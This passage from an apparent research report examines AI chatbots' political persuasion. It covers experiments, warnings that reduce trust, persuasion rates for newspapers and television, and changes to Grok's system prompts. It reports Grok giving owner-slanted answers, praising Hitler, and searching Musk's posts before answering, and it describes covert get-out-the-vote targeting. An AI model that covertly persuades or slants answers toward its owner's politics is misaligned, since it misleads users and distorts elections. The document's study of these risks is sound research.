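The evidence about advertising is harder to rebut. Chatbot users, unlike people who see an advertisement, have asked for an answer, but the people who moved by 9 or 13 points had agreed to take part in a paid survey. In the 2026 experiments, participants typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy they hadn't chosen. Someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close is unlikely to go on to debate immigration. Both of Hackenburg's teams acknowledge that such long political conversations may be rare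 outside surveys.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the team that had compared AI with debaters and canvassers questioned 2,782 of its participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

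The effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters have such conversations and when. As a rough calculation, suppose that 13 percent of voters use a chatbot for an election, as in Britain in 2024, and that all of them have a long conversation with a model that pushes the same view. If each moves by 12.9 points, average opinion across the whole electorate shifts by about 1.7 points. If the conversations took place several months before the vote and only 1.9 points of each person's shift remain, the average shift is about 0.2 points. The larger figure could decide a close referendum. It is also a high estimate, because few people would have such a conversation, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that views about candidates move less than views about policies.

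Persuasion is only one way to affect a vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to models that urged them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

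The models and prompts that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. The prompt to use facts and evidence, which worked best on opinions, raised signatures the least, by 16 points, while a prompt that let the model combine several techniques raised them by 24. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI's owner could therefore help one side by having the AI encourage that side's supporters to vote and say nothing to the others. The AI wouldn't need to say anything false, and an opinion survey wouldn't detect the effect. But signing a petition takes a minute, and these people were also paid to take part, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

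Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations, or a few at most. A person who uses an assistant every day may hear the same slant on a subject many times, in answers too short to feel like an argument. Repetition might keep an effect from fading, or she might stop noticing the slant after the first few answers. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers still have to test.

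## What distrust and warnings do to an AI's influence

In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Trust may not have been the reason, since people who trust AI may also be easier to persuade in general. To test whether trust matters, researchers have to change it and see whether persuasion changes too. Several teams have tried this by giving some people a short warning before they talk to a chatbot.

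### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each of the 2,144 participants held at least one of these beliefs and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

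Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version with a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside a politician from that party. In this version, Republicans also read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

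Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. In the control group, which read nothing about bias, agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points. Among people who had read the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 40 percent). In the control group, 34.4 percent of people dropped the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1 percent of those who had read the stronger warning. The warning's effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans.

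DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether people who think a source is against them stop listening and wait for the conversation to end. They counted the words people wrote and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, judging which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the control group, and there was little sign that they had become more dismissive. The researchers think the warning made people defend their party's side. However, arguing may not be what protected their beliefs, because people who find a chatbot unconvincing for other reasons will also argue with it.

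### Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning doesn't mention political parties. The paper is a September 2026 preprint that other researchers have not yet reviewed.

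In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Across both studies, people who had read a warning changed their attitudes 48 percent less than people who hadn't. The absolute difference was small, about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first study. The same warning made a difference of 3.2 points in the second, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second study also learned which side the model would take, which made no detectable difference.

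Participants rated their trust in generative AI before and after the conversation. The warning lowered it by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Even the largest fall in the confidence interval, 2.35 points, seems too small to explain why persuasion dropped by half.

A likely explanation is that the survey question was too broad. "Generative AI" covers recipes, translations and computer code as well as politics. Someone can still trust a chatbot for recipes or code but doubt its arguments about zoning after learning that somebody may have told it to take a side.

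The contrast was less sharp in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the stronger warning lowered general trust by 0.10 standard deviations and weakened persuasion by 0.22. But they found no evidence that the warning's effect depended on how much people had trusted AI beforehand. Surveys of general trust are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot could persuade someone in a particular conversation. That seems to depend more on whether the person thinks the chatbot is taking a side. General trust may still affect whether people consult a chatbot at all.

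### Why warnings about motives work better

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added almost no information, because at least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

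A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the policy it would support and an order to hide its goal. Their support for that policy rose by only 6.3 points. Like the Americans who read about Altman, they argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

A warning had much less effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot instructed to promote certain "sponsored" titles. Without a warning, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book. Among people who knew that the chatbot would promote some books and saw labels on them, 55.5 percent did.

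| What people learned beforehand | Source | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Companies try to reduce bias, but no AI is perfectly neutral | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, plus facts linking Altman to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| People can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
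| This is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| This is an AI, and these are its instructions to persuade you | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |
| The chatbot will promote some of these books | Salvi and colleagues | 9%, possibly chance |

The percentages come from different models, topics and scales, so they don't rank the warnings precisely. But both notices that had no effect told people only that the source was a machine or was imperfect, while the political warnings that worked gave people reason to think the source might be working against them.

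This pattern fits the theory of Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. *Epistemic Vigilance* argues that deception is a greater danger than incompetence, because other people are wrong about as often as we are, but their interests differ from ours and they may gain by misleading us. It compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still keep an eye on them, and pay closer attention when one seems careless or aggressive. People can thus be vigilant and still trust others, though not blindly. The warnings may therefore have made people more careful in one conversation without changing what they thought of AI in general.

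People have little basis for judging whether to trust a chatbot, because a conversation rarely reveals its owner's interests or its track record. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people instead judge a persona they have constructed from how the answers sound. A warning can supply some of the missing information.

Psychologists studied warnings about persuasion long before chatbots existed. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two reviews of earlier experiments, which found that people who expected a challenge to views they cared about thought of arguments for their own side and resisted the message. When the topic mattered less to them, the warning could at first move them towards the message before they had heard it, perhaps because they didn't want to feel gullible if it persuaded them later.

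This research may explain why the shoppers resisted so little. They had no opinion about the books to defend, and the chatbot's recommendations hardly conflicted with their interests, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and these were no worse on average than the others. A voter who has never thought about a ballot measure also has no opinion to defend, so a warning might not help her much either, although a bad vote could harm her more than a bad choice of book.

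People can argue back and still have an open mind. In *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, Mercier argues that people's reasoning is biased, which is risky when they reason alone but can be useful in a discussion, because each side looks for the best arguments for its own view. For this to lead to the truth, people have to change their minds when the other side's arguments are better. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT's position matched the consensus among economists, and the people who argued more learned less from it.

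### Discrediting a source as a form of power

Warnings can make an AI less able to correct false beliefs as well as less able to manipulate people. Suppose 100 people believe that tax cuts pay for themselves. At the rates in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, about 34 would give up the belief after talking to ChatGPT, but only 22 would if they had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. By spreading that warning, a politician could keep 12 people from giving up the belief without controlling ChatGPT or making any argument about taxes, which is also a form of power over belief.

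The politician wouldn't have to lie, either. The researchers took care to use only facts about Altman, yet they made the same company look left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats by leaving out the donations that didn't fit. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among people who saw the warnings, that gap was not statistically significant.

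Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how often the source misleads people. Suppose an honest chatbot moves users 10 points towards the truth, a captured one moves them 10 points away, and a warning halves both effects.

| Users who get an honest chatbot | Average shift without a warning | Average shift if everyone gets a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 8 points towards the truth | 4 points towards the truth |
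| 50 of 100 | None | None |
| 30 of 100 | 4 points away from the truth | 2 points away from the truth |

Under these assumptions, warning everyone helps only if most users have a captured chatbot. In the first row, warning only the 10 users with a captured chatbot would raise the average to 8.5 points towards the truth, but somebody would have to know who they were. Their chatbot's owner knows but has an incentive not to tell them. The effects may also not be equal in practice. Orchinik and Rand did not test how their warning affects accurate or socially useful persuasion, and they say researchers should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

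American politicians already accuse AI of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump, who has issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, often does this, and that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, warned in 2019 that computers automate human bias. Some left-wing organisers have urged people to give up ChatGPT. Such criticism can be justified, as some researchers have found a left-wing slant in models' political answers and others have found racial and gender bias. An accurate accusation helps people trust the source less where it deserves less trust. But the experiment suggests that a misleading accusation can work too, and most listeners can't tell whether an accusation is accurate.

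A chatbot with a partisan reputation may struggle to win people back by agreeing with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Their trust in AI afterwards was highest when the chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. Trust was lower when the chatbot belonged to the other party and disagreed. The drop was nearly twice as large when the chatbot broke expectations, either by disagreeing with people in its own party or by agreeing with people in the other one.

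Accuracy did not cause these differences, because the researchers assigned the chatbot's party and position at random. They had not planned the trust analysis, though, and none of the conversations changed people's own positions, so the experiment can't show whether losing trust would have reduced the chatbot's influence. Neutral wording may not restore trust. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) observes that readers may recognise that an article's language is neutral and still distrust the article.

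People who stop trusting one source may also turn to another. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who distrust human advisers come to rely on AI because it seems more competent or neutral. If so, attacks on newspapers and experts could increase the influence of whoever controls a chatbot. An attack on one chatbot could also benefit a rival's owner. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, has for instance blamed "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI. The experiments on warnings don't show which source people would turn to instead, because participants had only one chatbot to talk to.

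Discrediting a source rarely destroys its influence. ChatGPT kept 72 percent of its effect after the stronger attack, and the models in Orchinik and Rand's studies kept about half. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them still shifted their views by 6.3 points. That is nearly as much as professional canvassers moved people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had deliberately chosen issues on which people are easy to persuade.

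Warnings might have a larger effect outside an experiment because people are free to leave. Paid participants had to complete two or three rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who suspects a chatbot can close it or never open it. People who read the stronger warning about ChatGPT were less willing to use it again to challenge their political and economic opinions, so such a warning may reduce a source's audience as well as its effect on those who stay. But participants read the warning just before they talked to the chatbot. Someone who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge.

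## What newspapers, television and search engines show about influence over voters

The experiments with chatbots measured opinions, donations and petition signatures, but not votes in a real election. Researchers have been able to measure the effect of newspapers and television on votes because chance events in business and engineering sometimes determined who received a slanted source.

To measure how news affects voters, researchers need chance differences in what people see, because people usually choose their own news. Gregory Martin, who has studied Fox News, told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that the percentage of Republicans in the channel's audience is roughly double that in CNN's. Simply comparing the two audiences would make Fox's influence look huge, even though many of its viewers were conservative before they started watching.

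Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, describe three further obstacles to measuring the influence of news outlets. Outlets rarely change their politics, so researchers seldom have a change whose effect they can measure. Survey records of what people read and watch are often poor. An outlet may also adopt its audience's opinions rather than shape them.

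### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a source, among those it reached who were not already convinced. Suppose two similar towns have 1,000 voters each, and a new channel that favours a ballot measure is available only in the first. In that town, 250 people watch the channel and the measure gets 430 votes. The measure gets 400 votes in the second town, so the channel added 30. About 100 of the viewers (40 percent, as in the second town) would have voted for the measure anyway, leaving 150 the channel could persuade. The persuasion rate is therefore 30 out of 150, or 20 percent, although the measure's vote share rose by only 3 percentage points.

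In general, the rate is

(*v*₁ − *v*₀) / [(*e*₁ − *e*₀) × (1 − *v*₀)],

where *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the shares of people who vote for the measure with and without the channel, and *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the shares who watch it. In the example this is 0.03/(0.25 × 0.6), or 0.2. The formula subtracts *e*₀ because some people in the second town may get the channel another way, such as by satellite.

### When a habitual source changes sides

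The closest precedent for a company reversing its chatbot's slant is the *Sun*'s switch to Labour in Britain's 1997 election. The *Sun*, the country's best-selling daily, had strongly supported the Conservatives, but on the second day of the official campaign its front page endorsed the Labour leader, Tony Blair. Its owner, Rupert Murdoch, reportedly ordered the change, partly because Blair had reassured him about European integration and offered him friendly regulation. The *Daily Star*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*, which had endorsed no party in 1992, also endorsed Labour.

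A national survey interviewed the same people four times between 1992 and 1996 and again after the election. Ladd and Lenz used it to compare 211 voters who read one of the four papers before the switch with 1,382 who did not. Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent among the readers and from 32.2 to 43.0 percent among the others, so the readers' increase was 8.6 points larger.

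When Ladd and Lenz controlled for past votes, class, income and other characteristics, their estimates for all readers were as high as 14.0 points. For the 102 people who had read one of the papers at every interview before the switch, the estimates ranged from 12.7 to 25.7 points.

The first comparison implies a persuasion rate of about 17 percent. If the readers had moved towards Labour only as much as everyone else, 49.7 percent of them would have voted for it. Of every 100 readers, 50.3 would therefore not have voted Labour, and the papers won over 8.6 of them.

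These readers can't have chosen their paper because it supported Labour, since it didn't yet. The papers don't seem to have followed their readers either. The readers were 6.6 points more likely than other people to support Labour in both 1992 and 1996, and the gap widened to about 15 points only in 1997. Another 120 people, who had stopped reading one of the four papers before 1996, moved towards Labour slightly less than the rest of the comparison group.

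The sample is small, however, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 8.6-point difference is wide, from about 3 to 14 points. For the *Sun*'s 159 readers alone, the simplest estimate is 6.2 points, which is not statistically significant. But the estimates that adjust for readers' characteristics are between 8 and 13 points and are significant. Some readers may also have changed their minds after the 1996 interviews but before the endorsements, and the study cannot separate the effect of the endorsements from that of friendlier news coverage.

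An earlier study by Norris and colleagues found no effect from the *Sun*'s switch. Ladd and Lenz point out that the study's first interviews took place after the endorsements, so it would have missed anyone the papers persuaded immediately.

Ladd and Lenz estimate that the *Sun*'s endorsement may have supplied roughly 300,000 to 800,000 votes, or 8 to 20 percent of Blair's 3.9 million-vote lead, which was not enough to decide the election.

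The papers may have been more persuasive because their endorsements were surprising. Readers have more reason to take notice when a historically Conservative paper recommends Labour than when a Labour paper does. This is a conjecture, because the survey couldn't show how the papers changed people's minds. If it is right, a chatbot that people think leans left would be especially persuasive when it argued for a right-wing policy, and a slant in the direction people expect would influence them less than the British figures suggest.

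Only 12 percent of the switching papers' readers who had voted Conservative in 1992 changed to a Conservative paper between the 1996 and 1997 interviews.

### Fox News

Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Local cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and signed with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns could get the channel years apart. By November 2000, one company that had signed early offered Fox News in 32.5 percent of its towns, while another that had signed late offered it in 7.5 percent.

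DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. The two groups had not diverged before the channel existed, from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationally, probably enough to decide the close 2000 election. An earlier draft of their paper found no effect, which is a reason to be cautious about such a small shift.

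An effect of less than one point on the vote can mean that a channel persuaded a larger share of its viewers, because few people watch any one channel. In one version of the analysis, Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 points, and its arrival on cable increased the share of people who had watched it in the past week by 12.7 points. Dividing 0.42 by 12.7 and correcting for turnout and for people who already voted Republican gives a persuasion rate of 3.4 percent. Another version gives 8.3 percent.

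These rates depend heavily on who counts as a viewer. When DellaVigna and Kaplan counted only people who had watched for at least half an hour without a break during the week, the number of extra Republican votes stayed the same but the audience was much smaller, so the persuasion rate rose to between 11 and 28 percent.

DellaVigna and Kaplan also calculated persuasion rates from other researchers' data. In *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they explain that these estimates help apply their results to other media markets. The table adds the rate for the British newspapers.

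| What reached people | What it persuaded them to do | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven, 1998 | Turn out to vote | 26% |
| Phone calls to people aged 18 to 30 in two cities, 2000 | Turn out to vote | About 5% |
| A free subscription to the *Washington Post*, 2005 | Vote Democratic, by their own account | 11% |
| A 30-second political advertisement in a laboratory | Intend to vote for its sponsor | 8% |
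| Fox News, counting anyone who watched that week | Vote Republican | 3% to 8% |
| Fox News, counting only longer viewing | Vote Republican | 11% to 28% |
| Four British newspapers' endorsement of Labour, 1997 | Vote Labour | About 17% |

Persuading someone to vote at all is different from persuading her to change parties, so the canvassing figure is not directly comparable with the last three. A source's slant also doesn't guarantee which way its readers move. In the newspaper experiment, people who received the right-wing *Washington Times* instead of the *Post* moved towards the Democrats too, though not by a statistically significant amount.

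DellaVigna and Kaplan also found that Fox News raised the Republican vote share in Senate elections by 0.7 percentage points, although it covered few of the candidates. Viewers seem to have become more Republican in general. An auditor who tested a chatbot only on questions about candidates could therefore miss a slant that affects how people vote.

The effect also had not shrunk by 2004, though the channel's politics should have been clear to viewers by 2000. If viewers had been learning how much to discount what they heard, the channel's influence should have faded. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that viewers may not discount a source's bias enough even when they know about it, but a growing audience could also have kept the effect from shrinking.

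Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different accident, Fox News's channel number on cable. People watch a channel more when it has a favourable number, and Fox News's number did not correlate with the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. It also did not correlate with how much local satellite customers watched Fox News. If cable companies had given Fox News better numbers where people already liked it, those satellite customers should have watched more of it too.

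Fox News increased the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because the channel had a better position in the lineup. That is a large effect for so little viewing, but we can't safely assume that an extra hour a week would have 24 times the effect.

To estimate larger changes, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people choose channels close to their own politics and then move towards the politics of what they watch. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a channel from the model changed vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about what people would have watched instead, whereas the 0.3 points come from actual differences in viewing.

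### Rival sources in Russia and China

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas inside and outside NTV's range, after allowing for other differences. Access to NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3.

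NTV's effect was many times larger than that of Fox News in American towns. Fox News joined several national news broadcasters, whereas NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. Similarly, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels. But NTV was privately owned and favoured opposition parties, so the 8.9 points don't measure how far state television had moved voters from the choices they would have made with neutral reporting.

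A rival source has no effect on people who don't use it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because most students did not use it to look for politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites. Those students kept reading the sites after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially.

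Many of the students apparently did not expect foreign news to be worth their time until someone gave them a reason to look at it. They had not tried it and then rejected it. A user who is satisfied with her AI assistant's account of a tax proposal may have just as little reason to ask a second assistant.

### Entertainment and search rankings

A media owner can gain votes without slanting the news. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studied Silvio Berlusconi's private channels, which at first showed only entertainment and reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s. People in places that received the channels early were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, when he first ran for office, and the difference lasted for five elections. It was concentrated among the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly.

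Durante and colleagues also found that people who had watched these channels as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less interested in civic life, which may have made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple message. This is not power over belief in Prat's sense, because the programmes made no political claims that could be biased, so an audit of their accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The effect may not have been planned either, since the channels began more than a decade before Berlusconi entered politics.

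Search engines resemble AI assistants more closely than television does, since people come to them with questions. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants looked up candidates on a mock search engine, and some saw rankings that put pages favourable to one candidate at the top. These biased rankings could increase the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20 percent or more, for example from 50 people in 100 to at least 60. Many participants showed no awareness of the bias.

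The main criticism is that this is a laboratory result. Participants had the mock search engine as their only source, used it for one short session, and reported their preferences immediately afterwards. Some of the American participants chose between Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about. The Indian participants were real voters in the middle of a national election, which answers part of the criticism, but nobody measured how they voted. The experiments show that the order of results can influence people who know little else about the candidates, but not that a search company could move a national vote by anything like 20 percent.

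### How AI assistants differ from older media

None of these studies included an AI assistant, so applying their results to one is a matter of inference.

Unlike newspapers and television, an assistant answers each person in private. When the *Sun* endorsed Blair, its rivals and the Conservative Party could read the front page and reply the same day, but they can't reply to an assistant's answers if they haven't seen them. Privacy should therefore increase an owner's influence. It would also let the owner treat voters differently. Fox News had to show the same programmes to everyone who watched, whereas an assistant could encourage only one side's supporters to vote. But privacy also limits how far the owner's message spreads, because people discuss a striking front page with friends who never bought the paper, and they are less likely to pass on a routine answer from a chatbot.

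An assistant also leaves no fixed text for critics to inspect. Researchers could classify the British papers' politics in 1992 and 1997 because libraries keep old newspapers. An assistant's answers vary with the wording of the question, and its operator can change the system prompt after the election, so a past slant is harder to prove, which should help the owner. But while the slanted version is running, outsiders can ask it the same question thousands of times and count the answers, which nobody could do with a newspaper editor. The owner's advantage is therefore smaller where auditors test assistants continuously and keep the results.

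Because AI assistants answer on demand, they probably reach fewer people with political content than newspapers or television do, but have more effect on each of them. People who bought the *Sun* for the football saw its election endorsement anyway, but a chatbot asked for a recipe doesn't usually give an opinion on the election. A person who asks about a candidate is paying attention and may be about to decide. She can also raise an objection and get a reply, as she could with a canvasser but not with a television channel. AI summaries in search results fall in between, because people see them without choosing to consult an AI.

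Competition from rival assistants should reduce the influence of any one assistant's owner, as competition from additional channels reduced the influence of Fox News. Opening a second chatbot is also easier than getting a new cable channel. But the students in Beijing largely ignored the alternatives they had been given, and most of the Conservatives who read the four British papers didn't switch to a Conservative paper.

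Persuasion rates for older media allow a rough estimate of how many votes a slanted assistant could win. In Britain, 13 percent of voters used a chatbot for the 2024 election. If half of them don't already support the party that an owner favours, and the assistant persuades 3 to 8 percent of that half, the lower rates for Fox News, the party gains about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. At the British newspapers' rate of 17 percent, it gains about 1.1 points. These figures assume that everyone's assistant has the same slant. If the owner had only a third of the users, the gain would be about a third as large.

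## How owners and governments have changed what AI systems say

Estimates of how many votes a slanted assistant could win assume that its owner can make it give the answers he wants. Elon Musk has tried to do this with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. His attempts are unusually well documented because Grok answers people publicly on X, where Musk also complains about answers he dislikes.

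### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped giving results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for changing the system prompt without approval. Users had found the new instruction, and xAI removed it.

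On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed another unauthorized change to the prompt, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains. xAI promised to tighten its checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, but The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI did not say whether the same change was responsible.

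If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told people all over X, against the company's own rules. That would mean owners are not the only people who can slant a chatbot. But outsiders had no way to check xAI's account, and an owner may find it convenient to blame a rogue employee.

In June, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In the first week of July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. It was unclear whether Musk had personally ordered the new wording. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that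 Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Another of Grok's answers changed more plainly to match Musk's opinions. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk wrote that he would "fix that by morning", and WUSF (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, an issue Musk champions.

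The July instructions soon led Grok to praise Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the line about politically incorrect claims. On 11 July it added an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

The *New York Times* measured the effect of these changes with 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. It ran Grok with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and compared the answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that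 the left was associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData quotes. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the repairs after the Hitler posts also pushed the answers sharply to the left for a few days.

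xAI also offers businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison makes it likely that the instructions caused much of the slant on X, since an explanation based only on the training text would apply to both versions. They were a crude tool, though. A few lines in a prompt moved many answers the way Musk wanted, moved others the opposite way and set off a scandal within days.

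### Answers that followed Musk without an order

Also in July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

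The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ignored the one-word limit and produced a table of arguments for each side. SpaceDaily reports that the news agency AFP found Grok consulted Musk's views on only some questions. When asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok looked at polls and then at Musk's posts, and noted that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with Musk's vision.

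Willison found no instruction in Grok's system prompt to consult Musk's views; the prompt called for sources representing all sides. He guessed that the model had inferred that Musk's opinions were relevant because xAI made it, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

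While this lasted, Musk could have influenced some of Grok's answers just by posting an opinion on X, without an engineer's help. Inspecting the prompt would not have revealed his influence.

The published record of a system's prompts can also be incomplete. In February, Babuschkin wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do, and the company later posted them as promised. But xAI blamed the Hitler posts on a passage telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this passage was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand. Any test that reconstructs old versions of Grok, including the *Times*'s, depends on how complete the record of its prompts is.

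Secrecy is also hard to prove, even when users suspect it. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version for $300-a-month subscribers, refused to show its system prompt. Willison at first treated this as a deliberate block, but later added that a display error could explain it. Another user had extracted a prompt, but Willison noted that it might have been the ordinary Grok's, which the model could have found on the web.

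### Grok and Grokipedia since then

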